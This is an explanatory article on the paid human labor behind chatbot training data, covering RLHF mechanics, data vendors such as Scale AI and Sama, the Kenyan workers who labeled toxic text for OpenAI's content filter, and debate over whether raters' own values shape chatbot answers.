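# The human work behind chatbot feedback data: what journalists and labor researchers found

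## How feedback data for chatbots is made and who has studied it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT learn part of their behavior from people paid to write example answers, choose between a chatbot's outputs and flag harmful text. Researchers call these people data workers, annotators or labelers. Some work for outsourcing firms and others freelance on online platforms. AI developers use their work for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce outputs that score well on a second model that predicts human choices. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from journalists, labor researchers and the workers themselves, and most of it became public after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

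People disagree about whose judgments a finished chatbot reflects. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) gave an early answer in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, their paper on InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. They wrote that they had trained the model toward the preferences of their hired labelers, and that the instructions, the source of those instructions and the setting of a paid job had all influenced those preferences. Some people have since argued that the workers' own judgment enters the chatbot. Others think the workers apply the judgment of the client, the AI developer that orders the data. Still others argue that pace, pay and supervision shape what the workers record.

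### From predicting text to answering questions

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (RLHF), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then to dated events, a treaty on plant varieties and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that a base model will also reproduce the harmful or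 biased speech in its training text.

The human work starts with demonstrations, which are answers that people write for the model to imitate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data vendor (a company that recruits and manages data workers for clients). The contractors had done well on a screening test of how they handled sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers. Some of the prompts they answered came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors made up others, because few customers were yet sending plain instructions to GPT-3, the base model. The set had about 13,000 prompts. Engineers then trained GPT-3 to predict the demonstrations word by word, as in pre-training.

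Writing good answers is slow, and most people find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. The second round therefore had raters (data workers who compare or score a chatbot's outputs) rank four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and one of nine contains 36, so this round's 33,000 prompts would have yielded about 200,000 comparisons even at four answers each. Records of which output a rater chose are called preference data. Lambert notes that every answer on the screen may be wrong, in which case the rater marks the least bad one.

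Nobody can rate every sentence that a chatbot might produce, so the engineers train a second model to stand in for the raters. This reward model is a language model with a changed last layer, which puts out a single number, a score for the whole answer. To get from choices to scores, engineers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater chooses A is

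P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Only the difference between the scores matters. Adding five points to both changes nothing.

Suppose ten raters compare answers A and B, and seven choose A. The odds in favor of A are 7 to 3. Under the formula, the odds equal e raised to the power of the score gap, so the gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and nine choices out of ten give ln 9, about 2.2. Engineers train the reward model to reach these gaps through small corrections. For each recorded choice, they compute −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose, and adjust the model to make the average as small as possible. If the model gives A a probability of p, the sum for the ten raters is −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7.

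In practice, ten raters seldom see the same pair. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that most InstructGPT comparisons were each judged by only one contractor, to save money. The 7 to 3 split then exists only as a pattern across many single choices on similar pairs, and nothing in the data shows whether the minority cared about something different or clicked carelessly. When two contractors judged the same item, they gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Coyne lists combining several raters' judgments, for instance by majority vote, as a separate step between the ranking and the reward model. When each item has one rater, that step disappears and the judgments are combined inside the reward model, out of sight.

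Raters take no part in the last step. The language model writes answers to a new set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score only approximates what people would choose, and optimizing too hard for it can make the answers worse, so OpenAI's team subtracted a penalty that grew as the model moved away from the version trained on demonstrations. Training still favors the higher-scoring answer, even where three in ten raters preferred the other one. Engineers can then collect comparisons of the new model's answers and repeat the process.

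Feedback from 40 people had a large effect on GPT-3. The labelers preferred the answers of the full-size InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. However, these judges were largely the same people whose choices had trained the model. OpenAI also asked a separate group who had produced no training data, and that group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Because this group came from the same vendors, its ratings are little evidence of what the general public would prefer.

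Developers have changed their training methods since then. Some skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Developers now also use RLHF alongside training on tasks where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. Models now write many of the demonstrations and supply some of the ratings. According to Lambert, it is unknown how the makers of the newest chatbots divide the rating between people and models.

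### Demonstrations, preference data and safety labels

If a user complains to a chatbot about a neighbor's loud music, one data worker might write a good reply from scratch, which is called a demonstration. A rater might choose between two of the model's replies, preferring one that suggests a polite note to one that suggests calling the police, which adds one comparison to the preference data. Another worker might read a violent fantasy about the neighbor, with no reply attached, and give it the safety label "violence". A safety label is a category attached to a text or image and used to train a filter.

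Demonstrations and comparisons change what the chatbot itself tends to write, while safety labels train a separate detector that the developer can build into the product. The idea for the detector came from social media. TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* describes how OpenAI, like Facebook before it, trained a system to detect violence, hate speech and sexual abuse by giving it labeled examples.

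These workers could influence the chatbot in different ways, though all of them are commonly said to have "trained ChatGPT", which is loosely true. A worker who sorts texts into categories of violence probably has no effect on whether the assistant sounds warm or curt. If enough raters prefer confident prose, however, their shared taste could affect nearly every answer. Findings about one group therefore apply less to the others than the shared job title suggests.

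Some feedback tasks resemble safety labeling. The raters for InstructGPT also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected class, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgment. The team collected these answers to evaluate its models. It had at first asked the raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped that question because answering it required too much speculation about how someone would later use the text.

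### From the client to the worker

The contractors of 2022 worked unusually closely with their client, OpenAI, and could ask its researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. Bigger projects involve more intermediaries, and Lambert describes how a client buys preference data. The client first has to find a vendor, which can be difficult for a newcomer because vendors cannot meet all the demand and favor large or famous customers. The two companies sign a contract and agree on guidelines, the written rules that tell data workers how to judge or write, with long lists of priorities and corner cases. The vendor delivers the comparisons in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and a small contract costs about $500,000. Both sides use the first batches to settle what the client wants, and the client often throws away much of that early data.

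Clients need comparisons quickly because they work best when the outputs come from the model being trained or a closely related one, and they become less useful as the model changes. Demonstrations do not depend on any model's outputs, so clients can order them with less urgency.

Vendors organize their workers in different ways. Some, like CloudFactory in Kenya and Nepal, run offices that resemble call centers. Amazon's Mechanical Turk is a website where anybody can sign up for small tasks. Scale AI has operated somewhere between the two, with open registration followed by qualification exams, training courses and performance monitoring. Many of its workers knew only a website called Remotasks and did not know they worked for Scale. Dzieza (2023) found in *AI Is a Lot of Work* that neither company's website mentioned the other in 2023. Scale said it used a separate name because its customers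 demanded confidentiality. Scale also owns Outlier, a platform launched in 2023. Nieman Lab interviewed journalists who had taken on Outlier projects as newsroom jobs became scarce, none of whom had heard of the platform until shortly before.

Clients want secrecy because an order for data reveals what a developer is building and how, and the work needs so many people that leaks are hard to prevent. Vendors tell workers not to discuss their tasks, even with colleagues, and give projects code names such as Whale Segment or Pillbox Bratwurst. One woman in Texas joined a chat room of 1,500 people who were training something called Dolphin, which she later discovered was Sparrow, a chatbot from Google DeepMind. The tasks are often so small that workers cannot tell what they are for, and Dzieza told Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023) that many workers could not have revealed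 much even if they had wanted to.

The guidelines are just as hard to see, because labs normally keep them in house, according to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF. OpenAI published the full instructions for InstructGPT's labelers in 2022 but later deleted the document, and Lambert recovered a copy. Access to the guidelines matters in the dispute over whose judgment the chatbot reflects. If a rater prefers a cautious answer, only the guidelines can show whether the rater was cautious or the client asked for caution.

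### How outsiders find out

The strongest evidence comes from contracts and payslips, which can establish prices and dates that a company would rather not discuss, when someone gives them to a reporter. CBS News reviewed documents in which OpenAI agreed to pay the vendor Sama $12.50 an hour per worker, while the workers in Kenya earned $1.50 to $2 an hour. Such documents are rare, and they don't show how workers decided doubtful cases.

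Reporters depend on interviews with annotators. Dzieza spoke with more than two dozen over six months, and most asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing access to the platforms. Pseudonyms protect the speakers, but they also prevent readers from checking the accounts and vendors from answering them in detail. About half of the interviewees trained chatbots, while the rest did other work, such as sorting spam or labeling products for online shops.

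Reporters can also take the job themselves. Dzieza signed up for Remotasks and went through its unpaid training. He then tried to label clothing in photographs by following 43 printed pages of instructions, and by his own account he failed. A trial like this lets a reporter see the guidelines and interface directly, which interviews rarely do, but it reveals much less about what the work is like for someone who depends on the pay.

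In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Milagros Miceli of the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany recalls years of visits to data workers, among them young people in the slums of Buenos Aires and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria who labeled satellite images for drones. She came to think that the workers should do the research themselves. With colleagues at Weizenbaum and the Distributed AI Research Institute, she set up the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which data workers investigate their own workplaces. The project is modeled on a 100-question survey that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880 because he believed only they could fully describe their conditions.

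*Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, by Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, describes how the project ran. Between 2023 and 2025 it engaged 25 workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Venezuela, Syria and Germany, for 50 to 70 hours each. It paid them €35 an hour, the wage of a junior academic researcher in Germany. Each worker or group chose a question, received training in research methods and had an adviser from the organizing team. The workers interviewed or surveyed their co-workers, whom they had a budget to pay, and turned the results into 21 works, including reports, podcasts, comics and an animated film.

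Confidentiality agreements shaped these works as well. Three people who moderated Facebook and Instagram posts in Germany made a podcast that named their employer, Telus Digital, and its client, Meta. They used pseudonyms, distorted their voices and recorded in German, because their accents in English might have identified them. A Venezuelan worker who lives in Colombia signed her film with her own name but left out the names of the platforms and their clients. Local lawyers read every work before publication.

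Workers who study their own workplace can reach colleagues who wouldn't talk to a reporter, and they know what to ask. But the Data Workers' Inquiry chooses worker-researchers who already belong to works councils, unions, communities or advocacy groups, and its organizers say they want the research to help workers organize. Such people are probably more likely than other workers to have grievances. The project also covers content moderation for social media, which resembles safety labeling but has little in common with rating a chatbot's answers. Its findings are therefore good evidence that a practice exists, but poor evidence of how widespread it is.

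Outsiders cannot use a random survey to settle how widespread it is, because they have no list of the workforce to draw from. They do not even know how large the workforce is. In 2023 Dzieza could cite only a Google Research paper that gave the order of magnitude as "millions", with the potential to become "billions". He said in an interview for Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Behind the secretive work of the many, many humans* that people in the industry also considered "millions" a safe figure. That figure covers annotation for every kind of AI, from self-driving cars to online shops, and nobody has published a reliable count of the people who rate chatbots.

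Because the client names are missing, a researcher who learns exactly how one team of raters worked usually cannot say which chatbot their choices helped train, and so cannot look for traces of those choices in its answers. Similarly, a person who studies a chatbot's answers does not know who rated them or under which rules. Lambert describes the link from data to behavior as largely unaudited, because the companies keep industrial RLHF closed. As of 2026, Lambert writes, no open model, meaning one that anyone can download, had come with its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent public collections of human preferences, according to Lambert, are the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA.

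## The Kenyan contracts behind ChatGPT's content filter

Between November 2021 and March 2022, workers in the Nairobi office of Sama, a data vendor with headquarters in San Francisco, labeled violent, hateful and sexual texts for OpenAI. TIME published the details, including the contract price, in January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release. The case is strong evidence that the workers were badly paid, but because they were labeling examples for a filter, it is much weaker evidence that they taught ChatGPT its values, as people now often claim.

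### What the contracts paid for

In Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023), Billy Perrigo of TIME explained that he had already investigated Sama's work for Facebook when he learned that OpenAI was also a client. He reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four people who had worked on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Most of what the companies later disputed was based on these interviews, but neither company disputed the hourly price or the contracts' purpose.

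OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, for labeling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one for each subject. Later reports give higher numbers, possibly because they include supervisors. The count is about 50 in The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), for which the journalist Karen Hao interviewed some of the workers in Kenya, and 51 in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a Guardian report from August 2023.

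OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. Sama's most junior labelers, called agents, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month, then about $170. They also received about $70 a month because the material was explicit, and a commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, this came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. The quality analysts who checked their work could earn up to $2 an hour. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour.

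Sama told TIME that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but wouldn't say which jobs paid the higher amounts. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, told Kantrowitz (2023), in *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him*, that he and his colleagues made about $1 an hour and sometimes less. He may have been thinking of the basic salary, which alone comes to a little under $1. The range of $1.32 to $1.44 is probably the most reliable for the agents, who made up most of the team, because Perrigo had payslips to check it against.

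Sama said that the $12.50 also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, but it gave no breakdown of the other $11 or so. OpenAI told Kantrowitz it had believed it was paying its Sama contractors $12.50 an hour, and told The Wall Street Journal it had not known that the workers received only a small fraction of this. It's hard to believe that OpenAI expected the whole fee to reach the workers, because $12.50 was the price of a vendor's service, but it may well not have known how little they received.

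### Two minutes or eight

Three of the workers told TIME that they had to read and label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets. The two numbers imply very different jobs, even before subtracting any breaks:

| Passages per shift | Time for each | Agent's pay for each, at $1.32 an hour | OpenAI's price for each, at $12.50 an hour |
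|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama) | 7.7 minutes | 17 cents | $1.61 |
| 150 (workers, low) | 3.6 minutes | 8 cents | 75 cents |
| 250 (workers, high) | 2.2 minutes | 5 cents | 45 cents |

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, 1,000 words take just over four minutes. A worker with 250 passages of that length could not have finished reading them, let alone considered how to label them. A worker with 70 passages would have had time to read most of them twice.

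Both numbers could be accurate for different weeks. The Wall Street Journal reported that the passages were at first no more than two sentences long and later grew to five or six paragraphs, and that workers might read hundreds in a day. A labeler could get through 250 of the short ones without much trouble.

The contracts allow a very rough check of how many passages workers labeled per shift. OpenAI said the contracts were worth about $150,000 in total, which at $12.50 an hour pays for 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 nine-hour shifts. Workers would have labeled about 93,000 passages at 70 per shift, or 200,000 at 150 per shift. TIME reported that OpenAI sent tens of thousands. That fits Sama's figure of 70 better, unless two or three people labeled each passage or much of the time went into checking, both of which are common in this kind of work. The dispute therefore remains open, and it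 is unclear how carefully workers could read each passage.

### The images and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama began a separate pilot for OpenAI, collecting sexual and violent images, some of them illegal under US law. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images and billed $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to the billing document that TIME reviewed, some were labeled C4, OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Others showed rape, bestiality, or death and serious injury in graphic detail.

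Sama said the agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent additional instructions about "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. Sama's East African team objected, and the company ended the pilot and gave notice that it would cancel all its other OpenAI projects. It also dismissed the employees who had accepted the request without proper review. OpenAI called the matter a miscommunication. It said it had never wanted C4 images, had told Sama this as soon as it heard of them, and could not confirm what the files contained because it had not opened them. The images appear to have been unrelated to ChatGPT.

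Four employees said their managers also blamed the decision to leave OpenAI on Perrigo's article about Sama's Facebook moderators, which TIME had published on February 14. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues in a message that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The bad press and the illegal images came in the same month, and either could have led Sama to end the work.

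Sama delivered its last labels in March, eight months early. Most of the team moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. One worker recalled that when managers said they no longer wanted to expose people to such content, the staff answered that the work had fed their families. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop content moderation and all work on text.

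### What the labelers say it did to them

All four of TIME's interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally. Perrigo told Columbia Journalism Review that he did not see at first how reading could traumatize anyone, because he was used to moderators who watched videos. One source told him that after days, weeks and months of reading, the text gets into your head and stays there.

Others later spoke under their own names. Mathenge had sorted images for self-driving cars before Sama moved him to the OpenAI project. He told Kantrowitz that he saw his team withdraw and lose interest in coming to work. Mophat Okinyi, a quality analyst on that team, described insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. He told The Wall Street Journal that the texts about children made him avoid his new wife's young daughter. He did not tell his wife what he was reading, and she left him, saying he had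 changed. Alex, a colleague on the violence team, had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him at night until he fell asleep.

Sama provided counseling, but the four workers who spoke to TIME called the sessions rare and unhelpful, and one said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Okinyi said counselors asked him how his day had been and what plans he had. Sama said licensed therapists were available at any time, alone or in groups. It told The Wall Street Journal that its leadership had not known of the psychological effects, and told Perrigo, for a later profile of Okinyi, that no employee had raised mental illness or family breakdown while working there. OpenAI said it had understood that workers could get individual counseling and refuse any task without penalty, and that their exposure would be limited.

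These are the workers' own accounts, and there is no clinical study of the team to support them. Okinyi and Mathenge appear in most of the articles, so the evidence is narrower than the number of articles suggests. Some details conflict, including whether workers received psychosocial support. In the passage that DailyAI quotes from their petition to Kenya's parliament, four former workers deny receiving any, whereas Okinyi and Mathenge complained about the quality of sessions that did take place. The petition also lists post-traumatic stress disorder, paranoia and depression among the four workers' illnesses. Still, the accounts agree on the main symptoms, and nobody disputes what the texts contained.

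Mathenge and Okinyi both said they were proud of having made ChatGPT safer. Okinyi told The Wall Street Journal that he kept asking himself whether his input had been worth what he got in return.

Similar work has continued in Kenya without Sama. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes a man who spent eight hours a day annotating pornography frame by frame for an AI data company. OpenAI told the news agency AFP in 2025 that it has strict rules for its subcontractors on safety and fair pay, and that it acts when they break them.

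### Sama's promise to reduce poverty

Sama, which started as a charity in 2008, was an unlikely company for such a scandal. It promoted "impact sourcing", or giving outsourced work to people from poor backgrounds to help them escape poverty, and advertised living wages and an ethical supply chain for AI.

In *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) tested these claims at three Sama offices in Kenya and Uganda in April and May 2023. They interviewed 46 workers and managers and watched people work. Sama had invited them and arranged most of the interviews, which should have favored the company. The researchers also found other current and former workers without Sama's help. Some of these had lost their jobs as moderators for Meta or during an attempt to form a union, which probably made their accounts less favorable. By then Sama had moved to labeling images, so the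 study shows how the company treated its staff in general but isn't evidence about the OpenAI team.

An earlier randomized trial had found that people who received training and a job at Sama earned 40% more over three years than those who did not. Workers who had been at similar firms thought Sama was one of the better ones. But many Sama workers earned less than the company's own estimate of a living wage in Kenya, which was 27,469 shillings a month in 2022. One payslip showed a base income of 23,805, and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000.

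By that measure, the agents on the OpenAI project had a basic salary well below a living wage. The monthly bonus, worth about 8,600 shillings at the exchange rate of the time, raised their pay to roughly 29,600 before tax. They reached Sama's own living wage only because they were paid extra to read about rape and murder, which may explain why some of them were so dismayed when the work stopped.

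Sama's managers told the researchers that most employees had yearly contracts, but most of the workers reported contracts of one or three months, with a few as short as a week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited unpaid, sometimes for months. Software recorded whether each worker was productive, idle or on the wrong website, and those who missed their targets might stay an extra hour or come in on Saturday without pay. Some interviewees described male managers who demanded sex in return for jobs.

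These conditions make OpenAI's belief that workers could refuse any task without penalty look naive, because someone whose contract ends next week is unlikely to refuse much. OpenAI also said it set no targets, but a client can cause a harsh pace without setting any. Muldoon and colleagues found that managers at several levels enforced such a pace because they believed clients would otherwise take the work elsewhere.

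After the researchers presented their findings, Sama raised base pay to the living wage, made 12-month contracts standard, stopped using the monitoring software and set up systems to prevent unpaid overtime. Fairwork, the research project behind the study, scores companies out of ten on how fairly they treat workers. It gave Sama zero in August 2023 and five in December.

### A story with no obvious label

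In early March 2022, a Sama worker had to label an erotic story about Robin, Batman's sidekick. The story begins with a rape, but Robin later seems to take part willingly. The worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. The document TIME saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment.

The worker had read to the end, so she had to decide whether the first scene was enough to determine the label. Someone who read only the opening would have had no doubts. If OpenAI answered her, the label reflects the opinion of a researcher in San Francisco, and otherwise it reflects her own or her supervisor's. The finished dataset wouldn't show whose opinion it was.

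OpenAI tried to leave as few of these decisions as possible to the labelers. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built a classifier for harmful text using outside annotators. The researchers regarded an annotator's own judgment mainly as a source of error. In their view, vague instructions force people to rely on it, and the inconsistent labels then impair the model's training. They held regular sessions on hard cases and afterwards added examples and definitions to the instructions. OpenAI's auditors also checked samples from each category, and when an auditor and an annotator disagreed, the auditor's label was treated as correct.

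Sama's labels probably went into this classifier or an earlier version of it. Mathenge told Kantrowitz that his team's labels included child sexual abuse material, erotic sexual content, illegal, and nonsexual. The OpenAI researchers divide sexual content in nearly the same way: content involving minors, acts that could be illegal in real life, legal erotic content, and harmless material such as sex education.

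Under this scheme, the question about Robin is whether the story depicts a crime. The researchers note that "illegal" corresponded most closely to US law, so a worker in Nairobi would have been applying American rules on consent to a fictional character. Her answer might not have mattered much, because the classifier that Markov and colleagues describe gives one score for all sexual content and another for sexual content involving minors, but none for illegal acts between adults. The story would have counted as sexual content either way, though its score for violence might have changed.

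### A filter or RLHF

OpenAI confirmed to TIME that the Kenyan workers had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic text, which it later built into ChatGPT. It said their work had also helped remove such text from its models' training data. Perrigo's profile of Mathenge similarly described him as having spent months "reading and classifying" toxic examples. Hao called the filter a final check on the chatbot's output.

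Some of the texts came from the internet, and OpenAI's models wrote others. Real examples were too rare to fill every category. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, only 0.04% involved self-harm. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 write passages, specifying the subject, the narrator and the type of text.

Other accounts described the project inaccurately. Kantrowitz presented Mathenge's labeling as an example of RLHF, and the petition to parliament refers to a contract for "training ChatGPT". The mistake is easy to make because people did give feedback, a model learned from it, and ChatGPT came out better behaved. But in Kantrowitz's own article, Mathenge describes sorting passages into categories. He doesn't mention writing replies for a chatbot or choosing between two replies, which is the work RLHF requires from people.

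The difference matters because most conversations contain nothing for a detector to flag. A detector estimates the probability that a text belongs to each forbidden category. If a user asks whether to lend money to an unreliable brother, ChatGPT might advise him to protect his savings or to put family first. Both answers would score close to zero for violence, hate and sex, so the filter would let both through. Raters could have pushed the chatbot toward either answer, but labels like Sama's could not have made it cautious or generous about money, or given it a political leaning, at least not through the filter.

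The workers' labels could help determine what counted as forbidden content, which involves value judgments such as when a cruel joke becomes hate speech. But OpenAI had written the categories, and its auditors made the final decision on the samples they checked. The workers' own views could affect the labels only on borderline passages that nobody reviewed and where the instructions left room for judgment.

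The second use that OpenAI confirmed, cleaning the training data, makes the separation less complete, because a model that never sees certain texts may write differently about their subjects. An early version of the classifier described by Markov and colleagues labeled the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. A developer who cleaned training data with such a filter would unintentionally remove harmless writing about black women, and a chatbot later trained on that data might learn less about them. The researchers attributed the error to bias in text from the internet and did not suggest that the annotators shared that bias.

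A developer could also use a detector's score as part of the reward during RLHF, which would give the labels a more direct influence. OpenAI did not mention doing this in its statement to TIME.

Kantrowitz cited ChatGPT's refusals and its warnings about illegal sexual acts as evidence that the labeling had worked, but users can't tell from a refusal whether it came from that labeling or from other contractors' work. A filter can block an answer, but a chatbot that declines in its own words and explains why probably learned to do so from demonstrations or ratings. For InstructGPT, those came from a different group of contractors, most of them in the United States or Southeast Asia.

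The filter also protected people using ChatGPT in English better than those using other languages. Only about 5% of the examples in OpenAI's training set were in languages other than English, and the company had not properly tested the filter on them. Hao pointed out that someone using ChatGPT in Swahili, Alex's first language, could expect to see more of the material he and his colleagues had worked to keep out.

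### Kenyans on the other side of the work

Some Kenyan workers did contribute to RLHF. Hao met both them and the Sama workers for her book *Empire of AI* (2025). In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said that the Sama team had helped build a content filter, while tens of thousands of people elsewhere were teaching models what a good answer looks like. Her example was a woman called Winnie, who worked on Scale AI's Remotasks.

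Winnie's material was not especially disturbing, but she never knew when the next task would come. When Hao met her, she had been waiting months for one. When there was work, she worked up to 22 hours at a stretch to earn what she could for her children. Other Kenyans told CBS News that Remotasks sometimes closed their accounts for an alleged violation the day before payday. Scale AI said it had paid for all work that followed its guidelines. In March 2024, as workers were starting to complain publicly, Remotasks shut down in Kenya and locked everyone out.

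If Kenyans have influenced how a chatbot sounds or advises people, it was probably through jobs like Winnie's. There is much less evidence for this than there is about Sama. In the interview, Hao describes Winnie's hours and her worries about money, but not the answers she wrote or rated. Winnie never found out who the client was, so she doesn't know which chatbot she was training.

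## The view that data workers' own judgment enters the chatbot

Some people who study this work, and some who sell it, believe that a chatbot's answers partly reflect the taste and values of the workers who wrote and rated its training data. They argue that no guidelines cover every case, so workers often have to decide for themselves, and developers then train the model on those decisions. Dzieza found that the criteria raters receive range from honesty or helpfulness to personal preference. Either way, he writes, the raters are "creating data on human taste".

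Edwin Chen, who founded the data vendor Surge AI, thinks workers should have this influence. He told Dzieza that you can't get a good joke by having five people write one and combining them into a majority answer, and that annotation should capture people's creativity and values as well as their skills. Chen has a commercial interest in this view, since Surge competes on the quality of its workers, but he had some evidence for it. Google had taken Reddit posts, removed the context and sent them to workers in India, who labeled each post with an emotion. Surge's own workers, who knew American internet culture, judged 30% of the labels wrong. The Indian workers had labeled "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance and a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's as love. The missing context may explain some of these errors, and the task did not involve rating a chatbot. But choosing the funnier of two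 chatbot replies requires the same kind of knowledge.

### What workers contribute in a session

The woman in Texas whom Dzieza calls Anna trained Google DeepMind's Sparrow by talking to the chatbot all day, for about $14 an hour plus bonuses. She chose the subjects, which included science-fiction novels, mathematical paradoxes and children's riddles, and kept a notebook of ideas for days when she ran out. Sparrow gave two replies to each message, and Anna picked the better one and wrote down why. When both were bad, the project sometimes encouraged her to write a better one, which she did about half the time.

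Anna's rules required her to consider whether a reply was accurate, helpful and harmless, and to watch for replies in which the chatbot gave medical or financial advice or presented itself as human. But these aims can conflict. Dzieza asks whether a chatbot that explains how to make a bomb is better than one so harmless that it refuses every question. Few raters would hesitate to reject the bomb instructions, but if a user wants an honest opinion of a bad poem, the rater has to decide how much honesty is helpful.

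Another worker, on a site that appeared to belong to Surge, could rate replies by whatever criteria she wanted. She often asked the chatbot things that had come up with her seven-year-old daughter, such as which dinosaur was the largest, or had it write a story about a tiger. She told Dzieza she had not fully worked out what the company was trying to do. If her ratings were used to train a model, they included her own idea of how to talk to a child.

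People who write demonstrations have even more room for their own judgment. Dzieza describes contractors who write requests for tips on committing crimes, each followed by a polite refusal. The engineers have decided that the chatbot should refuse, but the writer decides whether it apologizes, explains the law or asks if something is wrong. One engineer told Dzieza about buying Socratic dialogues for up to $300 each, and another about paying $15 for a "darkly funny limerick about a goldfish". Guidelines can set the limerick's subject, but the writer has to come up with the joke. Other demonstrations leave little room for taste. One worker was showing a model how to write spreadsheet macros, where the main requirement is that the code works.

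The tasks Dzieza describes trying on Remotasks, such as labeling clothes, did not involve rating a chatbot, so his account of a rater's session depends on what workers told him.

### Journalists and screenwriters

Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes rating work on Outlier, Scale AI's platform. Eliza Partika, a freelance journalist in California, worked mostly in 30-minute blocks, reading real, anonymized conversations from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT. She rated the chatbot's replies with a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. For a cover letter, she checked that it mentioned the experience the job required and that the grammar and tone were right. For a question about Hamlet's soliloquy, she also had to verify that the analysis agreed with current thinking about the play.

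Careful readers checking a cover letter's grammar and job experience would probably reach the same result. The right tone is less certain, and a rater in Glendale might prefer a more confident letter than one in Manila would. Partika has to consider tone under the rubric, but she decides which tone is right. Cory Clark, a news reporter and photographer in Philadelphia who also worked for Outlier, said that what he brought from journalism included his knowledge of history and politics and his skill at reasoning and checking facts. Scale AI said it recruits journalists largely because they write and read well.

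However, the journalists all told Nieman Lab that much of the work was fact-checking. They looked up numbers and names and marked where a model had invented something. Two competent fact-checkers should agree on a date whatever their politics, so this part of the work only weakly supports the idea that personal values enter the chatbot. Partika's opinions also had little influence on the most sensitive subjects, because Outlier told its workers to flag explicit or sensitive conversations and leave them unrated.

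Flagging responses also takes judgment, because people disagree about what is inappropriate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that some tasks on Outlier involved identifying "inappropriate" responses, such as those with violent or other sensitive content.

Screenwriters and directors have also taken up this work as film and television jobs have become scarce. World Journal's *時薪上百美元 編導人員轉行AI訓練人 嘆自掘墳墓*, a Chinese-language article relaying Guardian reporting, covers people who train AI through companies such as Mercor for between $12 and $200 an hour. Ruth Fowler, a Los Angeles writer and producer who has worked on series for the BBC and Paramount Plus, taught a model to schedule an imaginary two-day shoot. The model had to read the script and emails, then work out the permits, the risks at each location, the daylight, the crew needed for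 every shot and the protection of child actors. On another job she taught a model to prepare a pitch for a show, work that a studio might otherwise have paid a development executive to do.

An anonymous documentary director compared his data work to being handed a shovel to dig his own profession's grave. He separated the voices in recordings where several people talked over music or a crowd, and described the speakers' looks and accents. Two listeners from different places might well describe the same accent differently.

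Fowler's case supports the view in a way that Anna's does not. A company that hires a producer to say how many people a shot needs presumably can't answer the question itself, so it can't have put the answer in its guidelines. Fowler mostly contributes knowledge of her trade, and another experienced producer might have drawn up much the same schedule. If the view is right about her, the model has learned how Hollywood producers work but perhaps very little about Fowler herself.

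### Cases the guidelines do not settle

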